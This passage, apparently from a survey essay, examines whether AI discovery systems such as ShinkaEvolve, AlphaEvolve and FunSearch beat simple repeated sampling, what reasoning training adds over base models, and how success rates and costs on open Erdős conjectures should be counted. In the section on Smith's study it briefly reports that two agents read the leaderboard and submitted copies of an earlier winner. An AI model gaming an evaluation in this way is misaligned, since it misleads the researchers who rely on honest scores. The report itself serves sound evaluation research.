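Conditioned sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling won on two, tied on two and lost on five, so the word "competitive" in the paper's title fits conditioned sampling better than independent sampling. ShinkaEvolve beat both baselines on the second autocorrelation inequality, the overlap problem and circle packing. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, and another run might well have changed a result or two.

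AlphaEvolve had set a record on all nine problems, so the choice of problems favoured it. It probably also had a much larger budget and more expert advice, but conditioned sampling equalled or beat it on four of the problems for $20 each. On the other five, conditioned sampling fell short even of the records from before AlphaEvolve, by a wide margin on the sphere problem. AlphaEvolve's search procedure may explain its records on those five, but so may its budget or its prompts, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

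Gideoni and colleagues argue that much larger budgets would probably not change the result. They cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on formal proofs of open mathematical statements and found that a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve.

The baselines also did well outside mathematics. In ten machine-learning competitions, each with a 24-hour limit, conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on six, and independent sampling beat it on two. AIDE beat both on the remaining four. The baselines needed an extra step here to fix programs until they ran, because first drafts almost always crashed. On ten programming-contest problems that call for good approximate solutions, each method wrote 50 programs per problem, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

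### The problem statement and the prompt

If several search procedures reach much the same result, something else must be limiting them. Gideoni and colleagues examined how people had set up the problems. For the uncertainty inequality, the AlphaEvolve team searched for the best function of a certain form with three adjustable coefficients, which lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed more coefficients and rescaled the formula to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then all reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. The change people made to the problem statement brought an improvement roughly twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

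The prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for the circle problem gives the best known total, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and names a suitable optimisation routine. ShinkaEvolve reached its record in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a plain prompt. When Gideoni and colleagues gave the expert prompt to their baselines, the results got slightly worse, at 2.626 for independent sampling and 2.621 for conditioned sampling. But independent sampling found the same record packing in 1,000 samples when it was given a function that calculates the largest possible radii for given centres. Giving every method the same expert prompt is therefore not necessarily fair, since the advice may address mistakes that only one of them makes.

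### ShinkaEvolve's 150 samples

These results bear on the best-known claim for ShinkaEvolve. Lange and colleagues reported that it beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing with only 150 programs, where earlier systems typically needed thousands. It improved the total radius by only about 0.005%, but the small number of programs is remarkable if it counts all the work.

Gideoni and colleagues suspect that someone developed the expert prompt by running ShinkaEvolve, seeing what went wrong and adding instructions to prevent it. This is speculation, but it fits ShinkaEvolve's much weaker results with a plain prompt. If they are right, the record took more than 150 programs, because that count leaves out the earlier runs.

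Lange and colleagues had also tested their own simple baseline on the circle problem. It edited the same starting program every time, without feedback, and improved more slowly than any other method they tried. ShinkaEvolve's usual method, which favours high-scoring programs that have not yet produced many variants, did best. Gideoni and colleagues found the same order on this problem, with independent sampling last. But ShinkaEvolve beat both baselines on only three of nine problems, including this one, so testing on this problem alone makes the search procedure look more useful than it generally is.

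The two teams disagree more sharply about scaffolds, programs that make several calls to a model and combine the answers. Lange and colleagues had ShinkaEvolve design scaffolds for questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They reported that the best scaffold clearly outperformed majority voting, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is used.

Their search scored each scaffold three times on 30 questions. Scores from so few questions are noisy, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, an effect known as the winner's curse. Gideoni and colleagues re-evaluated the winning scaffolds ten times and got lower scores. The scaffolds from automated search lost more than ten percentage points on the following year's questions, and majority voting lost about five. The new questions were probably harder, which would explain some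 of the loss for both. All the searched scaffolds ended up below majority voting, and ShinkaEvolve's beat the one from independent sampling in 49% of comparisons, about what chance would produce.

Gideoni and colleagues recommend testing every scaffold on a few questions, then retesting the top fifth on more. Because one lucky run can raise an average, they advise judging a scaffold by how often it beats its rivals in single runs. They also advise using at least 300 question evaluations for any final score. With these changes, independent sampling found a better scaffold, about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. Their experiment shows that a poor final test can spoil the result of any search, and that improving the test may help more than improving the search.

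### The Little Scientist

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026), an independent researcher, tested a more elaborate procedure, and the results went against his own system. For each new program, his agent had to write down a hypothesis, predict a score, write the code, test it and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stalled, a second agent proposed a new way to look at the problem. The task was to write an algorithm that finds the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The search produced a program called DALE. Averaged over 132 datasets, DALE ranked a real binding sequence above a scrambled one 84.2% of the time, compared with 80.3% for STREME, a standard tool.

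Smith had a useful algorithm and a log of hypotheses that seemed to explain it. About 17 of the 64 versions tested in the final phase had improved on the best so far, and at first he took this as a sign that the agent was reasoning from its failures. On 22 August 2026, before collecting any data, he registered a plan to remove parts of the procedure and see what was lost. Including later additions to the plan, he compared ten versions of the loop and ran each one ten times. All used the same model, GLM-4.7, and he scored each run on its first 15 valid programs.

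The baseline consisted of 202 attempts, none of which built on an earlier one. Of these, 114 used the full instructions and 88 used a prompt that left out the scientific method. Each loop was compared with the best of 15 such attempts, since both require 15 evaluations.

The best of 15 one-off attempts scored about 0.846 on average with either set of instructions. The full scientific procedure reached only 0.794, and it used about 111 million tokens per run, compared with 15 million for the 15 attempts. Seven of the ten loops did not beat the one-off attempts made with the shorter prompt. The simplest loop, whose prompt contained only the problem, the evaluation interface, the starting program and the last attempt, scored highest at 0.890 and used 7 million tokens.

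The agent also predicted scores poorly. Depending on the version, between 32% and 61% of the scores fell within the range it had predicted. Most of the misses were too optimistic, and its predictions did not improve with practice. Smith points out that independent attempts produce a rising curve if one keeps only the best score so far, so a log of steady improvement is weak evidence that an agent is learning.

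The loops had optimised their scores on 15 synthetic datasets. When Smith scored the programs on 53 real ones, the differences nearly vanished. The best program from the full procedure scored 0.877, the best from the simplest loop 0.874, and the best one-off attempt 0.876. Three open-source evolutionary systems, including ShinkaEvolve, scored about 0.85 to 0.86. One variant scored 0.882, but two repeats with the same setup scored 0.805 and 0.702, so luck probably played a large part. Smith concludes that such agents succeed through "sampling, selection, and remixing". He thinks the model already learned the useful ideas in training, and the search only extracts and recombines them.

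His evidence supports the negative half of this conclusion better than the positive half. Each one-off attempt was a session of about a million tokens in which the agent could use the web. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent benefits from carrying hypotheses and notes from one attempt to the next. It can't show that the agent did no useful reasoning within an attempt. The simplest loop also beat the one-off attempts by 0.044 on the synthetic data, so seeing the previous program did help there, though the advantage disappeared on the real data.

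The near-tie on the real datasets shows that one-off attempts can produce a program as good as the best from a loop, but someone would still have to recognise that program. The one-off attempt that did best on the real data had a middling score of 0.802 on the synthetic data, so nobody choosing by that score would have picked it. Among the attempts with the full instructions, picking the top scorer from a larger group tended to give a worse result on the real data.

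Smith used one model on one task. He acknowledges that his finding that simpler versions did better was post hoc, because his registered tests assumed that removing parts could not help. He also reports discarding a batch of one-off attempts because two agents had read the study's leaderboard and submitted copies of an earlier winner.

### Credit for the search and insight in the programs

When simple sampling matches a discovery system with the same budget, the credit for the result belongs to some mixture of the model, the evaluator, the budget and the people who set up the problem, not to the system's search procedure. But the comparison can't show whether the programs contain any insight, because both methods draw them from the same model. If one in every thousand programs from a model contains a brilliant idea, sampling and evolution will both tend to find one, so their results will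 match.

A better test of the model is to keep the search and replace the model with something cruder. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried this with FunSearch. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) reports that they could not find the same admissible sets with genetic algorithms that made random changes to programs. The model must therefore have contributed something that random changes did not, though it may have been only good programming habits. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that the search favoured short programs, and that a model trained on human code tends to write code with similar traits. The 2024 paper is also cautious about saying that the model understood the problem, since FunSearch generated possible answers and tested them, using a method that was not specific to mathematics.

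The researchers also studied the program that built the 12-dimensional admissible set and noticed that it treated groups of coordinates symmetrically. They then told FunSearch to look only for sets with this symmetry, which made the search space much smaller. The team recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that much larger admissible sets quickly followed. The first program had raised the lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the restricted search raised it to 2.2202. More than four fifths of the total improvement therefore came after people had spotted the symmetry. *X-evolve* later used the same symmetry to reach 2.2203. FunSearch's program contained the symmetry, but people recognised that it was useful, and it is hard to say which should count as the insight.

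Reading a program can't always establish where its ideas came from. AlphaEvolve produced a four-dimensional construction for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, that largely matched one in the literature, although nobody had given it the paper. It may have worked out the structure itself, or the model may have learned it in training. Georgiev and colleagues considered this a great example of AlphaEvolve finding deep structure, but overall they found it excellent at constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too long to find, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new idea.

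## Experiments on whether reasoning training adds ability or saves tries

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve select among a model's outputs without changing the model, but developers also use selection to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model makes several attempts at each training problem, and a program checks the final answers. Each update makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were trained this way, and they solve many problems on the first attempt that the base model, the version before this training, usually fails. The training may have taught them to solve new problems, or it may have taught them to give an answer on the first try that the base model would have reached in a few dozen tries.

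### Ten submissions from a million programs

This question arose from experiments on sampling rather than training. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) described a DeepMind system for programming contests. Its model wrote up to a million programs for each problem, half in Python and half in C++, using prompts with random topic tags and difficulty ratings to make the programs vary. The system ran each program on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them. It then ran the remaining programs on new inputs and grouped those that behaved alike. Because correct programs give the same outputs while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways, the system submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to a total of ten.

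Li and colleagues measured 10@k, the share of problems solved by ten submissions chosen from k programs. It is stricter than pass@k because the system also has to include a correct program among its ten submissions. On one set of contest problems, the best version solved 21.0% with 1,000 programs per problem and 34.2% with a million. Each tenfold increase added between two and six percentage points.

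In ten Codeforces contests, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% and made an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Li and colleagues also reported how many programs it generated before choosing which to submit. Without that count, readers would think AlphaCode usually solved a problem on its second or third try.

Two years later, *Large Language Monkeys* showed how much repeated attempts alone could raise success rates. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software faults in the SWE-bench Lite test with one attempt each, and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems with one attempt each, and 57% with 10,000.

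The last result is a doubtful measure of mathematical ability. Brown and colleagues did read 105 solutions with correct final answers that another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had given to grade-school problems, and the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them. But that model was much larger, and the problems were much easier.

### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used repeated sampling to find out what RLVR adds. They compared models before and after training, using Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a mathematical version of the 7-billion-parameter model, and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The six sets of mathematics problems ranged from grade-school exercises to the 2024 AIME. They drew 1,024 attempts per problem on the AIME and one other competition, and mostly 128 on the rest. They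 also tested models on programming and on problems with pictures.

With one attempt, the trained models were well ahead of the base models. But the base models improved faster as the number of attempts grew, and they overtook the trained models somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

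Longer training widened the gap. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's scores on 821 competition problems it had not trained on, at successive points in its training with GRPO, the most common RLVR algorithm.

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled the single-attempt score and lowered the score at k = 256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised the single-attempt score by 3.2 points and lowered the score at k = 256 by 4.4 points.

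Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes good answers more frequent without adding new ones. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved. The base model also assigned the trained model's solutions about as high a probability as its own most typical ones, though this check covered only two problems. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k.

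Pass@k can detect new ability. Yue and colleagues tested a small model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and it scored clearly above its base model at every k tested. This makes the result for RLVR more convincing.

However, the paper overstates how uniform the result is. It says that base models consistently surpass trained ones at large k, but in its own comparison of six RLVR algorithms, the model trained with Reinforce++ was about half a percentage point ahead of the base model at k = 256 on all three problem sets. Leads that small could easily be luck. The GRPO figures in this comparison are from 150 training steps, so the comparison probably shows only that brief training does little harm at large k.

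### Right answers from wrong reasoning

These mathematics tests are graded only on the final answer, so a model that makes hundreds of attempts can hit a short answer by accident. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would be right once in a thousand tries on average, which would "solve" 23% of the problems within 256 tries and 64% within 1,024. Models guess less blindly than this, but a high pass@1024 on the AIME is still weak evidence of reasoning.

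Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They removed AIME problems that the base model sometimes got right without writing out any reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. Among problems with a clear verdict, the base model had given at least one sound solution to five out of six, and the trained model to four out of six. Their programming results showed the same crossover, and they point out that a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

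Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that many of the base model's correct answers rested on bad reasoning. They illustrate this with a 2024 AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus, where BD is a diagonal.

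The correct answer is 480. As the rhombus turns, the squared diagonal gets as close to 480 as one likes but never reaches it. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly treated the rhombus as a square. Only one square fits the curve, and its squared diagonal is 960. The model then placed a corner √2 times too far from the centre, at (a/2, a/2), where a is the length of the diagonal. This second mistake halved the result to 480, so the final answer was correct.

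Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, named after the chain of thought (CoT), the working a model writes before its answer. It uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts a sample as correct only if both the answer and the working are right. Suppose a model makes 1,024 attempts at the rhombus problem, four reach the correct answer, 480, and one of those four has sound working. Its pass@256 is 68%, and its CoT-Pass@256 is 25%.

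Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier experiments, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is better evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier sets, and the training brought no improvement on Minerva. They suggest that this is because the trained model was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

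The stricter measure requires reading thousands of solutions, a job Wen and colleagues gave to another model with 8 billion parameters. It judged each solution three times, and the result held whether they required one, two or three favourable verdicts. They also checked some difficult cases by hand. But the judge was instructed to treat missing steps as a fault, so a base model that writes short, patchy solutions would lose marks even where it had the right idea. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how fully the trained model writes out its work. The hand checks by Yue and colleagues support the opposite conclusion, but they cover very few problems and a smaller model. Neither result settles how much of the base models' success at large k is guesswork.

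Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding right answers should improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, sound solutions will on average receive a higher reward than their group's mean, and training will make them more common. But training also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In their training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier practice questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

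### Longer training and better-aimed training

Another reply, from the 2025 paper ProRL by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, is that the models had not been trained for long enough. Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model began to explore. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), ProRL argues that prolonged training extends what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model. Wen and colleagues describe a more mixed result, in which new patterns of reasoning appeared but the model also scored somewhat lower on pass@k.

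Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, another 2025 project, which found that training produced statistically significant gains when models were allowed up to 1,024 attempts. The trained model's lead was especially persistent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the team concluded that the base model was probably guessing on other tests. But Yue and colleagues had seen a base model overtake its trained counterpart on an earlier version of LiveCodeBench, so the outcome seems to depend on the model, its training and the type of problem.

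Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful numbers so far in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts per problem in each round. In the table, "targeted" training is their own method, which gives the most weight to problems the model failed in all eight attempts and skips those it solved in at least four.

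| Test and model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base | 64.5% | 88.2% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5% | 86.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500, targeted | 75.6% | 89.4% | 91.6% | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025, base | 7.4% | 20.9% | 26.4% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8% | 22.6% | 26.3% | 36.2% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025, targeted | 9.9% | 26.2% | 32.0% | 46.8% | 63.3% |

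With ordinary GRPO, the crossover came before the eighth attempt on MATH-500 and at about the sixteenth on the AIME, much earlier than the "tens or hundreds" of attempts in the 2025 study. As a rough estimate from the same data, one attempt by the GRPO model was worth slightly more than two by the base model on MATH-500 and slightly less than two on the AIME. On MATH-500, the GRPO model solved 77.5% of problems in one attempt, while the base model solved 76.2% within two attempts and 83.8% within four. Someone with a reliable checker could have got the same benefit by running the base model two or three times. Without a checker, the training is much more useful, because there is no good way to tell which of the base model's attempts is right.

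Some of the gain came from presenting answers correctly rather than from better reasoning. Base models often put the answer in the wrong place or format, where an automatic marker misses it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues therefore marked more leniently than usual, which raised the base model's score on every test. They think part of what short training does is make models follow instructions better.

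They also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. During ordinary training the model began to solve a fair number of these, which contradicts the view that training adds nothing. But it stopped solving even more problems that the base model could solve, so the total fell. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the apparent gains and some of the losses are probably luck.

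Ordinary training loses rare solutions because they seldom appear in the sampled attempts. Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that if the base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. GRPO rewards an attempt for doing better than its group, so the model learns nothing from a group of eight failures. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make the model's outputs less varied, and the rare solution can vanish before training has reinforced it. Zhou finds that the losses are mainly on problems that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but often enough to have a fair chance within 256 attempts.

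The two 2026 studies treat these problems in opposite ways. When the base model fails all eight attempts at a problem, Zhou's method keeps the trained model's behaviour on that problem close to the base model's. This preserves rare solutions but is not meant to find new ones. In three training runs, it beat ordinary GRPO both with one attempt and with many. The targeted method of Chen, Zheng and colleagues concentrates on the failures. It makes the failed attempts less probable, which leaves more probability for everything else, including solutions the model has not yet produced. In their tests, it was the only method that matched or beat the base model at k = 256 on all four sets of problems.

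This undermines the broadest reading of the 2025 result, that RLVR can't take a model beyond its base, but it doesn't overturn the finding that the usual recipe mostly saves tries. The largest gain, ten points on the 2025 AIME, amounts to three problems out of 30, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters. Because the training is expensive, most public experiments use models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

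*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* claims in its subtitle that every gain at one attempt comes with a loss at many attempts. If this refers to average scores, it conflicts with the results of targeted training, whose averages rose or held steady at up to 256 attempts. But the paper states its condition in terms of individual problems, and a model's average can rise while it gets worse at some of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is more optimistic and claims that training on a curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

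The distinction between adding ability and saving tries may be less sharp than participants in the debate assume. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that a model's chance of completing a long argument is roughly the product of its chances of completing each step. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes the argument about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it succeeds about once in eight. The trained model has learned no new kind of step, and the base model could in principle have found the same solution. But nobody would have run it a million times, so a user who now gets the solution in an afternoon has good reason to call it a new ability.

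### Three scores for one model

A developer can describe the same model with a single-attempt score, a majority-vote score or a best-of-k score, which is another name for pass@k. Reporting any of the three is honest if it is labelled, but they can differ enormously. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a right answer to 98.4% of 128 competition problems within 10,000 samples. Of the methods for choosing an answer without the answer key, which included majority voting, the best scored 41.4%. For 73 of the 128 problems, the samples included a right answer but the method chose a wrong one. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the method's score by less than one percentage point.

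A made-up test of 100 problems shows how the scores can differ and how training can change each one. Suppose a base model is right in 60% of its attempts for each of 50 problems. For each of another 40, it is right in only 2% of attempts, and some wrong answer is more common than the right one. It never solves the last ten. Training then raises the 60% to 90%, but the model no longer gives any right answers to ten of the 40 problems.

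| Score | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 31% | 46% |
| Majority vote of many attempts | 50% | 50% |
| Best of 256 | 90% | 80% |

The single-attempt score is the one that matters to someone who asks once and can't check the answer. It is also the natural one to compare with a student's exam score, but it can rise by half, as it did here, without the model getting any better at the problems that are hard for it.

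The majority-vote score depends on which answer the model gives most often. It doesn't change in the example because the training only made the model more consistent about answers it already preferred. This suggests a test that doesn't need a large k. If a trained model's single-attempt score clearly exceeds the base model's majority-vote score, the training must have made right answers more likely on problems where the base model preferred a wrong one. Majority voting works only when answers are short enough to match, so it can't be used for proofs or essays.

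The best-of-k score measures the model combined with a perfect checker, so it may be the most relevant of the three scores for a mathematician with Lean and a large budget. When the answers are short whole numbers, the score also includes problems the model got right by luck.

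## Tests on open problems chosen in advance

Experiments on reasoning training use problems with known answers, so a program can mark thousands of attempts and count the failures. On open problems, most of the public evidence is announced successes, and outsiders don't know how many other attempts failed. Tao pointed out this weakness in a 2026 lecture.

Researchers can make sure failures are counted by choosing the problems, the budget and the checker before any model starts. A fixed list of problems prevents them from leaving out the ones that went badly. A fixed budget defines one attempt, so they can't quietly try again or give extra time to a promising run. A fixed checker defines success before anyone has seen the outputs. The model can still try and reject hundreds of ideas within an attempt, but these use up its budget, so the success rate already accounts for them.

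### FrontierMath Erdős

The most careful test of this kind comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) reports how five models did on 68 open conjectures. Bloom is a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing the problems of Paul Erdős. The site listed 652 open problems, and Bloom picked those he thought most interesting and difficult. Each had to be hard enough and important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

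A model had to prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean, so it could also succeed on a false conjecture. A program called Comparator checked every submission against a trusted copy of the statement. This stopped a model from proving a similar but easier theorem, changing a definition until the conjecture became trivial, or assuming the result as an axiom. The models had no internet access, but they had Lean, computer algebra software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

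Each model made one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra disproved conjecture #74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved #126 for $247 in 16 hours.

A budgeting mistake nearly raised the score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the team calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. Astra also disproved #1, but at a cost of $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count that result after recalculating the costs. The correction is fair but imperfect, since the model had planned its work around a larger budget.

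Two successes are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A model that could solve 2% of such conjectures would score zero in about a quarter of runs, so 3% against 0% would by itself be weak evidence that Astra is better. Further attempts made the evidence much stronger. Astra went on to succeed in all ten attempts at #74 and #126, each for less than $300, whereas the other four models had failed in all eight of theirs.

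A score based on Lean proofs may also understate a model's mathematical ability, because the model can find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalising it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example of how long a formalisation can be. An OpenAI model had earlier resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

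The choice of problems probably lowers the score too. Bloom could include only conjectures that were still open in August 2026, after many people had already tried AI systems on Erdős problems. He estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of this calibre by then, so the 68 on his list exclude some that suited earlier models. The list also reflects the tastes of Erdős and Bloom. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which all the sums of pairs are different, so one new insight about such sets might conceivably solve several conjectures at once.

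### Fourteen successes on five conjectures

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, usually with larger budgets and sometimes with changes to the software around the model. They kept these separate from the benchmark score. The table includes the attempts from the original run.

| Conjecture | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
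| #74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

The remaining seven conjectures also stayed unsolved, apparently with no more than one completed attempt each.

Astra's chance of success varied from conjecture to conjecture, so the 3% score should not be read as its chance of solving any given one on the list. All 14 successes fell on five conjectures, and ten of them on just two. If every conjecture had the same 3% chance per attempt, the successes would be scattered, with hardly any conjecture solved twice. The number of conjectures solved does not show this difference, because three attempts at each of the 68 conjectures, at 3% per attempt, would solve about six, and Astra solved five in roughly that many attempts.

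No other shared success rate fits either. The rate could be no higher than about 1.3% for 172 failures in a row to have a 10% chance. At that rate, six successes in six attempts at a given conjecture would happen about once in 180 billion tries. The rate would have to be about 79% for the ten straight successes on #74 and #126 to have a 10% chance, and then 172 failures in a row would be practically impossible. The larger budgets of the extra attempts can't explain the pattern, because all ten of those successes cost less than $300.

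The conjectures must therefore vary greatly in difficulty for Astra, as the programming problems did for Codex, so the 3% is a poor guide to how many more it would solve with further attempts. The results suggest that Astra can solve a couple of the conjectures reliably and a few others sometimes, and that its chance on most of the list is small or zero.

The 172 failures put some limits on that chance. If at least three of the 56 unsolved conjectures had a one-in-three chance per attempt, Astra would almost certainly have solved one of them in three attempts each. The failures are much less informative about small chances. If all 56 had a 1% chance per attempt, every attempt on them would still fail about 18% of the time, so nobody can yet tell whether they are beyond Astra or just need more attempts. The one-in-three record on #548 and #571 probably overstates Astra's chance on those two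 as well, since they were singled out only because an attempt succeeded.

Adamczewski and Bloom also compared the arguments where a problem was solved more than once. After what they call a superficial look, they think the six disproofs of #74 contain three distinct arguments, the four proofs of #126 also contain three, and the two disproofs of #1 are essentially the same.

The three proofs of #126 that Astra found differ in strength. The problem is to find how many different primes must divide at least one of the sums when a set of n whole numbers is added in pairs. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that this number grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős wanted a proof that it grows faster. Astra's proofs give lower bounds of order n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). Any of them answers Erdős's question, but the paper states the theorem with n^(1/2), the strongest. This is a sensible way to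 report mathematics, but someone who read only the theorem would expect too much of a typical attempt.

### The cost of a success and the cost of a solution

Thirteen of the 14 successful attempts cost between $47 and $617, and the other cost $1,384. The successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, while all the attempts cost over $220,000, so about 98% of the money was spent on failures. The full total comes to about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved, some 135 times the average cost of a successful attempt. If a company accurately reported the cost of only its successful runs, readers would underestimate the cost of getting a solution by a factor of more than 100.

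If a share p of attempts succeeds, each success comes with (1 − p)/p failures on average. The cost per solution is therefore

cost of a success + ((1 − p)/p) × cost of a failure

The benchmark run had 33 failures for each success. At $300 per failure and an average of about $230 per success, the total cost per success was about $10,100, close to the paper's rough figure of $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom remark that this may be a modest price for resolving an important open problem.

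The cost per solved conjecture rises to $44,000 with the extra attempts because the easiest conjectures were solved first. The benchmark run solved two conjectures for roughly $20,000, and the next $200,000 or so added three. Only about $1,300 of that went to repeating the successes on #74 and #126. The comparison is slightly unfair to the extra attempts, however, because the $20,000 seems to assume that each attempt stopped at $300. Given the mistake over prices, the benchmark run presumably cost nearer $37,000.

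Neither average is much use to a mathematician who wants a particular conjecture solved. Astra's disproofs of #74 cost $159 each on average, and it might not solve some of the 56 at any price. The averages are more useful for judging a claim that AI can now solve important open problems for a few hundred dollars each, which describes the successful attempts fairly but the whole project very poorly.

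### Conjectures that few people had tried

Success rates are far higher on less demanding problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Tsoukalas and colleagues had collected the conjectures to test AlphaProof Nexus, a proof-search system that combines language models with a specialised prover. They started with 2,649 and had Google's Gemini model pick 500 that were interesting and suitable for automated proof but not famous. A Gemini-based agent translated these into Lean, and eight were later dropped for technical reasons.

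| Test | Model | Budget per conjecture | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 492 conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 30% |
| All 492 conjectures | GPT-5.5 | $50 | 26% |
| All 492 conjectures | Gemini 3.5 Flash | $50 | 22% |
| Random sample of 100 | Claude Fable 5 | $200 | 44% |
| Random sample of 100 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $200 | 43% |
| Random sample of 100 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | $200 | 29% |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved more than 40 of the 100 conjectures in the sample, but neither solved any of the 68 in FrontierMath Erdős, even with a larger budget. The description "AI solves open mathematical conjectures" is true of both tests but doesn't indicate which success rate to expect. Most of the sequence conjectures have probably had little attention. For 47% of them, the database entry for the sequence lists no links or references, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed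 37% of the whole set.

The share solved also depends on the budget. Adamczewski found that it rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear sign of levelling off at $200.

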